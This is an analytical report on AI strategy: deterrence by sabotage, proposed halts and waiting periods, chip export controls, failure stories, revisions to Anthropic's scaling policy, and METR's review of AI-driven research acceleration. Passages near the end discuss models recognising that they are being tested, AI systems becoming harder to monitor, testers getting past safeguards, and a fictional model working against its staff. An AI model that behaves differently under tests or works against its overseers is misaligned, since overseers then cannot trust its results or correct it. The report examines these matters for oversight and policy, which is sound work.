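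Both sides could be right, in which case sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would still be useful, because it would slow the racing state and reveal that state's intentions. The original paper described a stronger outcome, a standoff in which "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". A strategy that counts as useful whether or not the rival races is hard to test, and its supporters could help by saying what result they would count as failure.

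Critics mainly fear that MAIM would start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers describes how each side could have a reason to attack first, because it would expect to be attacked if it seemed close to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence, but also warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, the only threat left would be a missile strike.

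Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, and that MAIM at least adds warnings, gradual steps and talks. This is a fair point, since a strategy should be judged against its alternatives, but those include other strategies as well as a race without MAIM. Mazarr proposes one in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing, and make their societies and data centres resilient enough to absorb an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience.

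Governments can't easily hedge between these strategies, because the two recommend opposite things. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation, while Mazarr wants data centres hidden, dispersed and hardened. A government that did half of each could fail to reassure its rivals and still have data centres that wouldn't survive an attack. The choice depends largely on whether superintelligence will arrive gradually. Mazarr assumes it will, but acknowledges that a single, profound threshold could change everything.

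Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China will mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

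Multiplying these gives about 25%. The inputs are one person's guesses, and adding ten percentage points to each would raise the result to 39%, while subtracting ten would lower it to 15%. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. In some of those cases the race would continue in bunkers, but in others the two nuclear powers would go to war. Someone deciding whether to promote MAIM needs to know how likely each outcome is, and no one in the debate has estimated this.

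### A halt, or a wait of 60 to 90 days

MIRI wants governments to set the limit much earlier, before anyone gets close to automating AI research. In 2023 its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for a moratorium on frontier AI that signatories would enforce, if necessary, by bombing a rogue data centre. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train AI models, track chips to check that members comply, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt would last until AI development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

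MIRI says the key assumptions behind Yudkowsky's proposal are that outsiders can detect AI progress at some level and stop it there, and that doing so prevents smarter-than-human AI. This seems to clash with MIRI's own doubts about sabotage, because if attacks on data centres only cause delays, it is not obvious why they would enforce a halt. The best answer is that a delay is worth more at an early stage. Delaying a rival by six months achieves little if it can then rebuild and finish a dangerous system, but much more if it is still years from having one and inspectors can see it rebuilding.

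A cap on computing power also has to keep working as algorithms improve. Suppose the cap is a hundredth of the computing power needed to build something dangerous, and better algorithms divide that amount by three each year. The safety margin would last ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If a ban on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the margin would last about 11 years. These figures are invented, but they show how much the margin depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part to enforce because a few people can do the research with little equipment. MIRI's researchers concede that new methods of developing AI could make their agreement less effective.

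They also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Whether it could exist depends partly on what each government thinks its own restraint would achieve. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with a nuclear standoff, and a simplified version of the model shows the difference. Let V be the value of winning, D the cost of a disaster, I the cost of trying, and π the chance that the attempt goes well. If waiting keeps everyone safe, a state should try to win only if

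V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

The worse the disaster would be, the larger the prize must be to justify racing. With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.5, the prize must exceed 102. But if the rival will build the AI anyway, and is just as likely to cause the disaster, waiting doesn't make anyone safer. The harm from the disaster then cancels out, and the condition becomes V > I/π. With the same I and π, any prize above 2 is worth racing for, however large D is.

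If there is a chance q that restraint by one state leads the other to hold back too, the condition becomes V > (I + q(1 − π)D) / π. Even if q is only 0.2, the prize has to exceed 22, so a small chance of influencing the rival makes racing much less attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers more hope for a moratorium, using a model in which the downsides of a race can outweigh the benefits of winning it. It cites earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. The models can't show whether China would respond to American restraint, but they show why campaigners for a halt should care so much about that question.

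Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a halt, but in September 2026 he called for the industry to slow its gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation. One proposal is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The aim is to prevent a chain of AI systems in which each builds the next without human intervention or understanding.

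Critics who want a halt say this would gain very little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports waiting periods in principle but gives modest estimates of their effect. The last two measures in the table are Anthropic's own. Lotz (2026) reported on the training delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

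| Measure | Median delay in Lifland's model |
|---|---|
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Anthropic's experimental wait of 14 days, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| A six-week delay to one of Anthropic's large training runs | 2 to 3 days before dangerous abilities arrive, probably a slight underestimate |

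The delays are short partly because the company can continue its research with its previous model during a wait. Lifland's estimate for the legal wait is also generous, since it assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Häggström (2026) is harsher about Anthropic's 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of the company's models would follow once AI starts improving itself. Even if every wait were a complete stop, six would add up to only 12 weeks.

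A red cell playing an AI company would find other ways to weaken the law. The wait applies to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, so the company could release a series of models that are each slightly better than the last. Amodei acknowledges that AI's role in AI research is a broad spectrum, which is the same difficulty MIRI found in Hendrycks's line. The company could also make fewer, larger improvements so that it waits fewer times. That would backfire, because large jumps give researchers less chance to notice a problem in one model and fix it before the next. A regulator could respond by making the wait longer for bigger jumps, if it could measure them.

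Critics on the other side think the law is unnecessary. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, was responding to Amodei's September essay, but his objection also applies to the November proposal. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants to rely on product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". On this view, companies that think they are moving too fast can slow down without a new law.

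*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply that safety needs regulation as well as liability. Amodei is probably right about the worst cases. A company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to avoid a small chance of an enormous disaster. But Sacks and Häggström, who agree on almost nothing else, have found the same weakness in his position, which is that a voluntary wait of 14 days needs more explanation if he believes the current pace is dangerous. The usual explanation is that a company that stops alone will lose its lead to a less careful one. Amodei makes a similar argument about countries, writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

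Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the competition with China. If making superintelligence safe takes many years and the American lead is much shorter, the United States can't get enough time by slowing down unilaterally. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. In terms of the model above, the pause is an attempt to raise q. It could fail if China saw it as a chance to catch up. Amodei mentions White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that some cooperation is possible. Sharing control of a technology would be much harder, though.

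The deepest disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though Mowshowitz complains that the essay asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. A few months of delay at the right moment could be very valuable if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, the delay is useful practice for a much longer one. Neither has proposed a test that a government could use to find out who is right before the delay ends.

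### Chip export controls

Amodei's plan depends on another strategy, chip export controls. Amodei wants the United States to maintain them while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. The November essay argues that the American lead, which the controls are meant to protect, is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If the controls fail, the United States will have less time to wait, and if they provoke China enough, it may also get less cooperation.

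*Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, an essay by David Bray in the Stimson Center's Red Cell Project series, criticizes how the US government makes such rules. Bray argues that adversaries keep turning American technology policies against the United States, and that officials no longer work out beforehand how this could happen, as they did during the Cold War. He wants a permanent team of people, assisted by AI, to attack every technology policy before the government issues it. The team would also watch for signs of evasion afterwards, such as new front companies.

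Bray gives three main examples. Iran built a network of front companies and middlemen to get around controls on technology with military uses, then used the network to help other countries do the same. Russia presented itself as a supplier of rocket engines with fewer restrictions than American ones. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, and cited national security, as the United States had.

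The examples show that opponents adapt, but Bray chose them knowing how they ended, so they don't show how often a red team would have predicted the response or how many false warnings it would have given. Some details are also doubtful. Bray says that Russia marketed its RD-180 engine to European and Asian countries but names no buyer, and the engine's main customer was American, since it powered the Atlas V rocket.

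The order of events makes the gallium case look less like a failure of foresight. In 2010, during a dispute over a collision at sea, Japanese importers reported that China had cut off their supplies of rare earths, another group of materials whose production it dominates. In 2018, the US Department of the Interior put gallium and germanium on its list of critical minerals, minerals that the economy needs and whose supply is vulnerable to disruption. So four years before the chip controls, the US government knew about the weakness and had seen China apparently exploit a similar one. A red team could easily have suggested that China might restrict these two metals in response to chip controls, though this evidence didn't amount to a forecast that it would.

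Bray also argues that a red team could have predicted the restrictions that China imposed in December 2024. But Bray's own account dates China's first restrictions on the same metals to 2022–2023, so a red team was hardly needed to predict more. A red team might still have helped by making officials find other suppliers before they tightened the controls again, but only if someone had acted on a warning that was already public.

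Something similar happened with the loophole that let Chinese firms use American chips remotely. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be put to dangerous uses. So officials were worried about remote access almost three years before the November 2026 rule on data centres abroad. In both cases, the government took longer to act on a weakness than to notice it, and Bray's proposal deals mainly with noticing weaknesses.

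A fairer test of Bray's idea would record the predictions in advance. Before each new export rule, a red team could name the three countermoves it considers most likely, with a rough probability for each, and an outsider could check the list two years later. The limit of three is important because a team that writes down 50 countermoves will nearly always include the one that happens, and officials can't prepare for all 50. The government could also ask a few trade lawyers for three guesses each, to see whether the red team does better.

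Applying the process to every technology policy would take time, and if word of a coming export rule got out, Chinese buyers could use the delay to stock up on chips. Officials who have to order a red team for every minor rule may also start treating it as a formality. It would make more sense to start with rules that are hard to reverse or that give a rival an obvious way to retaliate.

A countermove can do harm without making the controls backfire. China's mineral restrictions disrupted supplies for Western manufacturers, but they didn't give Chinese developers more computing power. Someone could accept that harm and still support the controls. The controls would backfire if they led China to build its own chip industry. Bray writes that the vulnerabilities can be more severe than the original threats, but doesn't try to measure either.

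Supporters of export controls have mostly responded to evasion by asking for tighter rules. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's November essay backs three more bills, including one on chip security. Tighter rules can close a known loophole, but the dispute is about whether, over several rounds, each new restriction hurts China more than China's response hurts the United States, and whether the American lead lasts long enough for anyone to use it. Lifland thinks the lead is much too short for a slowdown by one country to be enough.

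### Failure stories

Critics usually challenge a strategy's assumptions one at a time, whereas a failure story describes how several things go wrong in sequence. The best-known failure story about AI is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In the story, an American company uses AI to automate its own research, and China steals one of its models. Staff later find evidence that the newest model is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee keeps using the model, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other the committee slows development, and people survive, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

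A story like this can test a strategy by showing how its parts affect one another. In *AI 2027*, the theft narrows the American lead, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks on the Chinese project. But the threat of sabotage has already led China to move much of its computing power to a well-protected site, so the attacks do little immediate damage. The same issues arise in the debate over MAIM. The writers decided how well the attacks would work, as RAND's designers did with their scenarios, but a supporter of MAIM can still use the story to ask what would have had to be different for the sabotage to succeed.

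Failure stories, like pre-mortems, assume that a disaster has happened and explain how it came about. A pre-mortem, though, begins with a plan. *AI 2027* describes what its writers think could happen, and nobody in it carries out a strategy that they recommend. They say that even the ending in which people survive is not a recommendation. Readers can trace the disaster to choices by a fictional company and a fictional committee, but not to a clause in a bill that someone could rewrite.

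A pre-mortem also brings together the people who can change the plan. The readers of *AI 2027* include legislators and AI researchers, but they read it separately, and none of them has to produce a list of changes. *AI 2027* is also a single story that its writers had to agree on, whereas a pre-mortem may produce a dozen. One of those might be too dull for a published scenario, such as a story in which the agency in charge couldn't afford to hire anyone.

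None of the critiques or stories discussed here reports a pre-mortem run by Klein's procedure. Groups that hold pre-mortems may prefer not to publish the results, because a frank list of ways their strategy could fail would give opponents their best arguments.

The AI Futures Project now has a plan that it could test this way. Lifland describes pausing AI research and development, negotiating an international slowdown, and resuming only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party "seems determined to race", and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Suppose the group's leader announced that it was 2029, that the pause had collapsed after four months, and that the race had resumed at full speed. Somebody would probably blame the word "seems", because American officials who had opposed the pause from the start could have decided after the first difficult meeting that China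 was determined to race. The plan would be harder to abandon early if it set a minimum length for the talks and listed the evidence that would justify resuming.

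## How written-down assumptions have fared against events

A plan that lists the evidence that would justify abandoning it is easy to check later. Few AI plans do this, but several are now old enough that anyone can compare their assumptions with what happened.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In its October 2023 plan for managing frontier risks, OpenAI assigned research on those risks to two named teams, according to Narayanan and colleagues. One was the Superalignment team, whose job was to make AI systems act as people intend, even when the systems are far more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, and moved the remaining members to other research groups.

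OpenAI's plan took for granted that the team would continue to exist. People rarely write down such assumptions. The US Army's planners, for example, didn't write down that there would still be an Army. In Narayanan and colleagues' summary, the document has no signpost for the team's collapse, though a leader's resignation would have been an obvious one.

Researchers can work on alignment without a team of that name, so the change doesn't show that OpenAI did less alignment work. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it also promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over four years. OpenAI could keep that promise without the team, but only OpenAI could check whether it did.

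### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of safeguards and required the next level once a model became dangerous enough. If those safeguards weren't ready, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI, a research institute, also interprets the first version as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

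The promise rested on the assumption that Anthropic could either build the safeguards in time or tolerate waiting for them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions by July 2026.

| Date | Main changes | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements to a model instead of three; safeguards described by their goals, not by specific measures | Frequent testing left too little time for better tests, and specific methods went out of date |
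| March 2025 | No more commitment to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous abilities don't arrive grouped in neat levels |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Misuse was more likely to come from users who got around a model's safety rules than from theft |
| February 2026 | A complete rewrite, without the promise to pause whatever rivals do | One company can't make the whole industry safe |
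| April 2026 (two revisions) | A clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; trustees may request outside reviews | Readers had found the wording of the threshold unclear |
| May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | The old one didn't track the threat closely enough |
| July 2026 | Another revision of the threshold for AI research; unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular staff | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive for a growing company |

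Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month it first put these safeguards into use. A red cell playing a developer might well loosen a requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic's reason is also plausible, and the timing alone can't show which explanation is right.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it published an account of what it had hoped for and what had happened (Anthropic, 2026). The policy had pushed its staff to build stronger safeguards, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

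Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to produce clear moments of alarm that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models came close to the thresholds, and nobody could tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those passes didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

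Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help with the most demanding safeguards by the time it needed them, but governments had moved slowly. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security "currently not possible". The company also blamed "heightened competition" in a press statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Version 3.4 describes the danger that a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on and set the pace, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". So Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected an assumption to fail, before events had tested that assumption. Assumption-based planning encourages such foresight, but withdrawing the promise means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept it.

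People dispute whether Anthropic had named a signpost. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic employee points out that earlier versions of the policy said the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. A critic commenting on the post's LessWrong copy replies that employees had never described the policy that way in conversation, and that it read as unconditional. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

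The employee is right that the warning existed, but it was a poor signpost because it identified Anthropic's rivals as the companies to watch without specifying how far they had to fall short. Anthropic itself counts the rivals' frameworks as a success, so an outsider could hardly have known that the condition was close to being met. The clause was a hedge for Anthropic, but not for a legislator who had decided that no law was needed because companies had promised to stop by themselves.

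Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, or strong evidence that every competitor close to matching them can make a strong case for safety. If a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation supporters of a halt fear most, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

The revisions also matter for the Illinois audit law, because the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between late February and early July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but an annual auditor would have to work out which promises applied at which time.

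### METR and the factor of two

Anthropic's policy now requires a public risk report every three to six months, which gives outsiders something to check. The most disputed fact is how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Two weeks before the February rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) warned in its log of policy updates that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating research. Under Version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects AI to improve at twice the earlier rate and if automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

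METR found the first of these reports unconvincing. It objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research.

The August report said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR also read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

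In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate on the same day. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

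A measurement this rough can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's August wording was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out the doubt in the private version, which readers needed. The threshold is also too ambiguous to be a good signpost. Anthropic's policy mentions that earlier or easier thresholds with milder consequences might be sensible. For instance, an estimate of 1.5 could trigger an outside review, which would give everyone time to argue about the measurements before much depended on them.

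The definition matters even more than the measurement. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much the two differ. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, treats AI capability as the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

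Anthropic's policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Twice that pace means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve by a factor of 27 (3^3), or three ordinary years of improvement in one. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easy discoveries run out sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If the threshold had been a doubling of productivity, Anthropic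 would probably have crossed it long before the dispute over the 1.97 figure.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, but although METR could publish its conclusions, readers have to trust it about the size and cause of the acceleration. METR's subjective estimate is that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the increase.

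Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under a different agreement, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither. However, these reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, while the November team had also seen internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed researchers. Reviewers with more access learn more that a company wants to keep secret, and the Illinois auditors can expect the same problem.

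Anthropic changed its position soon afterwards. In its securities filing in early November, it had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra argued that it had already done so. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The order of events doesn't prove that METR changed anyone's mind, but an outsider had done the job of a strategy red team by challenging the factual basis of a plan while the plan could still change.

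### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Faster algorithms also undermine the assumption in several AI laws that the computing power used to train a model indicates how dangerous it is. Narayanan and colleagues found this assumption in SB 1047 and the four senators' framework. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a company could match a model at the 10^26 line with a tenth of the calculations after about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). At 27-fold a year, it would take about eight months. Neither rate is an industry-wide measurement, and a small company doesn't get Anthropic's discoveries immediately. But METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so a law that counts only calculations would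 not have captured it.

The assumption has held better for the leading developers, whose models stay above the threshold because they keep using more computing power. It is weaker for developers who reproduce those models' abilities with less, as DeepSeek did with R1. If the best model of 2026 can help someone make a weapon, a 2028 model that reproduces its abilities can too, and it might use too little computing power to reach the threshold.

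Legislators kept the computing threshold anyway. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets it at 10^26 calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally counted a developer's spending on computing power, but the amended act uses California's revenue figure. Revenue is a good test for sparing small companies paperwork but a worse one for judging danger, because a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it sells anything.

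California planned for the line to go out of date by requiring its technology department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. A scheduled review at least makes someone check the line, but it is less useful than a signpost because nobody has said what evidence would justify moving the line.

Anthropic's 2024 policy used a better measure, "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as well as calculations. A fourfold increase triggered new tests. But outsiders need the company's help to estimate it, whereas they can roughly estimate the number of calculations from which chips were used and for how long.

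### Tests that the model recognises

The senators' framework would have licensed models after testing them, and better access for auditors in Illinois would help mainly by letting them run tests. Both assume that a model behaves in a test much as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, puts that assumption in doubt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, recorded its expectations before the evidence came in. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews, published research and internal analysis to set out how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some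 faster than they had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anyway, which is what Anthropic asks of its models, so that figure doesn't mean the model was hiding something in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts where awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). According to the post, Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That criticism is fair, because without such an estimate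 nobody knows how far to discount a good result.

Good test results can be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If the tests are representative, a tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them and the tester trusts only the other 40, that limit rises to about 7%. This still assumes that the 40 tests resemble real use.

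Under its policy, Anthropic now wants outside reviewers who know how tests can mislead, which is a small improvement. An audit law would need to go further. Illinois could ask auditors to compare test results with records of how the model behaved in ordinary use, although a company's customers may object to auditors reading their conversations.

### Assumptions that held, and the trouble with counting

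Several assumptions have held up. Anthropic found that it could deploy its third level of safeguards at a reasonable cost. It had also hoped that its policy would influence the law, and California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish similar frameworks.

Safeguards against misuse have improved too, as people who favour gradual progress on safety assumed they would. AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours for a model of the next generation, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, so the evidence supports plans that rely on better safeguards but not plans that rely on perfect ones.

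DeepMind's 2025 assumption that AI could speed up its own development also looks right, if METR's estimate is roughly correct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the acceleration several months ahead of the one described in *AI 2027*, a story with one ending in which almost everyone dies.

Assumptions that fail get more coverage than assumptions that hold. News outlets report that a team was disbanded or a promise withdrawn, but rarely that a safeguard kept working at a reasonable cost. The cases above share this bias, since each was included partly because something went wrong.

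Any long list of assumptions is also likely to include some that fail. The CSET study found 24 shared assumptions. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be a 92% chance that at least one failed and a 44% chance that three or more did. A critic who finds three failures has therefore learned little about whether the planners chose their assumptions badly.

Hindsight adds to the problem. In 2023 it was reasonable to expect governments to act once the danger became clearer, though it now seems obvious that a company would struggle to keep a burdensome promise while its rivals moved ahead. Anthropic wrote its account of its original hopes in 2026, so it chose which ones to list after it knew how they had turned out.

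AISI's record is more reliable because AISI stated its expectations before the events. Even so, four researchers worked on both the warning and the follow-up, and predicting that a trend will continue is easier than predicting that one will begin. A fairer count would start with a complete list written before the events, such as DeepMind's five assumptions, and have someone outside the company score every item, including the uninteresting ones, on a date fixed in advance.

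## Language models as critics of plans

A team may need days to list all of a plan's assumptions, while a language model can produce a list in seconds, along with a dozen failure stories and an opponent's likely moves. These lists tend to read well, so a planner can't tell from reading one whether it includes the assumptions that matter. Researchers have started to check, mostly with forecasting questions, which are easier to score than plans.

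### Asking a model what its answer will depend on

A crux is a factual question whose answer would change a conclusion. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same event many times and noted the facts on which the forecasts disagreed. They then checked whether a model could name these cruxes in advance.

One set of events came from 15 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. A small model with web search forecast each event about 30 times. A larger model, which was given only the question, named cruxes in response to 11 prompts. In one prompt, a pre-mortem, the model had to assume that the consensus forecast had turned out badly wrong, then say what forecasters had missed if they had been too high and what they had missed if they had been too low.

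The other set was 59 college basketball games. One small model both forecast each game nine times and named the cruxes in advance. When naming the cruxes, it had all the scouting reports that the forecasts drew on.

For scoring, 25 predicted cruxes and 25 cruxes from the forecasts were grouped so that those in each group raised the same question. Reber and colleagues counted the share of groups that contained cruxes from both sources. They then shuffled the source labels among the cruxes, without changing the groups, and counted again.

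| | Piles with both colours | After shuffling | Events below their own shuffled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 13% | 39% | 55 of 59 |
| Metaculus | 40% | 71% | 13 of 15 |

This means that the questions the models named in advance were systematically different from those on which the forecasts disagreed. It doesn't mean that the models did worse than random guessing, because the shuffle reuses the same cards. In the Frontier case, the model's advance question was whether the airline would keep enough cash. The forecasts also used facts from web searches, such as the bankruptcy of a rival, Spirit Airlines. A model that had seen only the question could hardly have predicted that. But the basketball model had all the evidence, and its gap was almost as large.

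Vague wording explains only part of the gap. When Reber and colleagues asked the basketball model for more specific cruxes, the gap narrowed from 25 to 16 points. They pooled answers from the pre-mortem prompt with those from the other ten prompts, so the study can't show whether the pre-mortem prompt did better than the others.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Most of the models were small, another model judged which cruxes matched, and a second batch of predictions changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points. The score also counts every crux equally, so a model could identify the three that matter, miss twenty that don't, and score badly.

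A further problem for planners is that the test compares a model's cruxes with what divided the forecasts, which may not be what decided the airline's fate. A model would lose points for identifying a real danger that all the forecasts had overlooked.

### Comparing many runs

Reber and colleagues recommend running a model many times on the same question and comparing the answers in pairs. Suppose Illinois asks a model, in three separate sessions, how likely it is that an audit will make a developer delay a dangerous release by 2030. The answers here are invented:

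| Run | Estimate | Will auditors test the models? | Will developers pay the fine instead of complying? | Will the law survive until 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| C | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing A with B shows that the estimate depends on whether auditors test the models, and comparing A with C shows that it also depends on the fine. B and C give the same estimate for different reasons, so even runs that seem to agree are worth comparing. The state could then find out what auditors plan to do before considering the fine.

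Comparing all 36 pairs of nine basketball forecasts cost an estimated six to eight cents, not counting the cost of the forecasts themselves. Five of the nine forecasts yielded 61% of the distinct cruxes found using all nine. Reading a single forecast also worked better than asking for cruxes in advance, although it still missed many of the basketball cruxes.

But this method can't find an assumption that every run shares. All three runs above assume that the law survives, so comparing them doesn't reveal that Congress might override it. For the same reason, it could easily miss unwritten assumptions like those in the Army's doctrine. Someone still has to read the runs and look for assumptions they all share.

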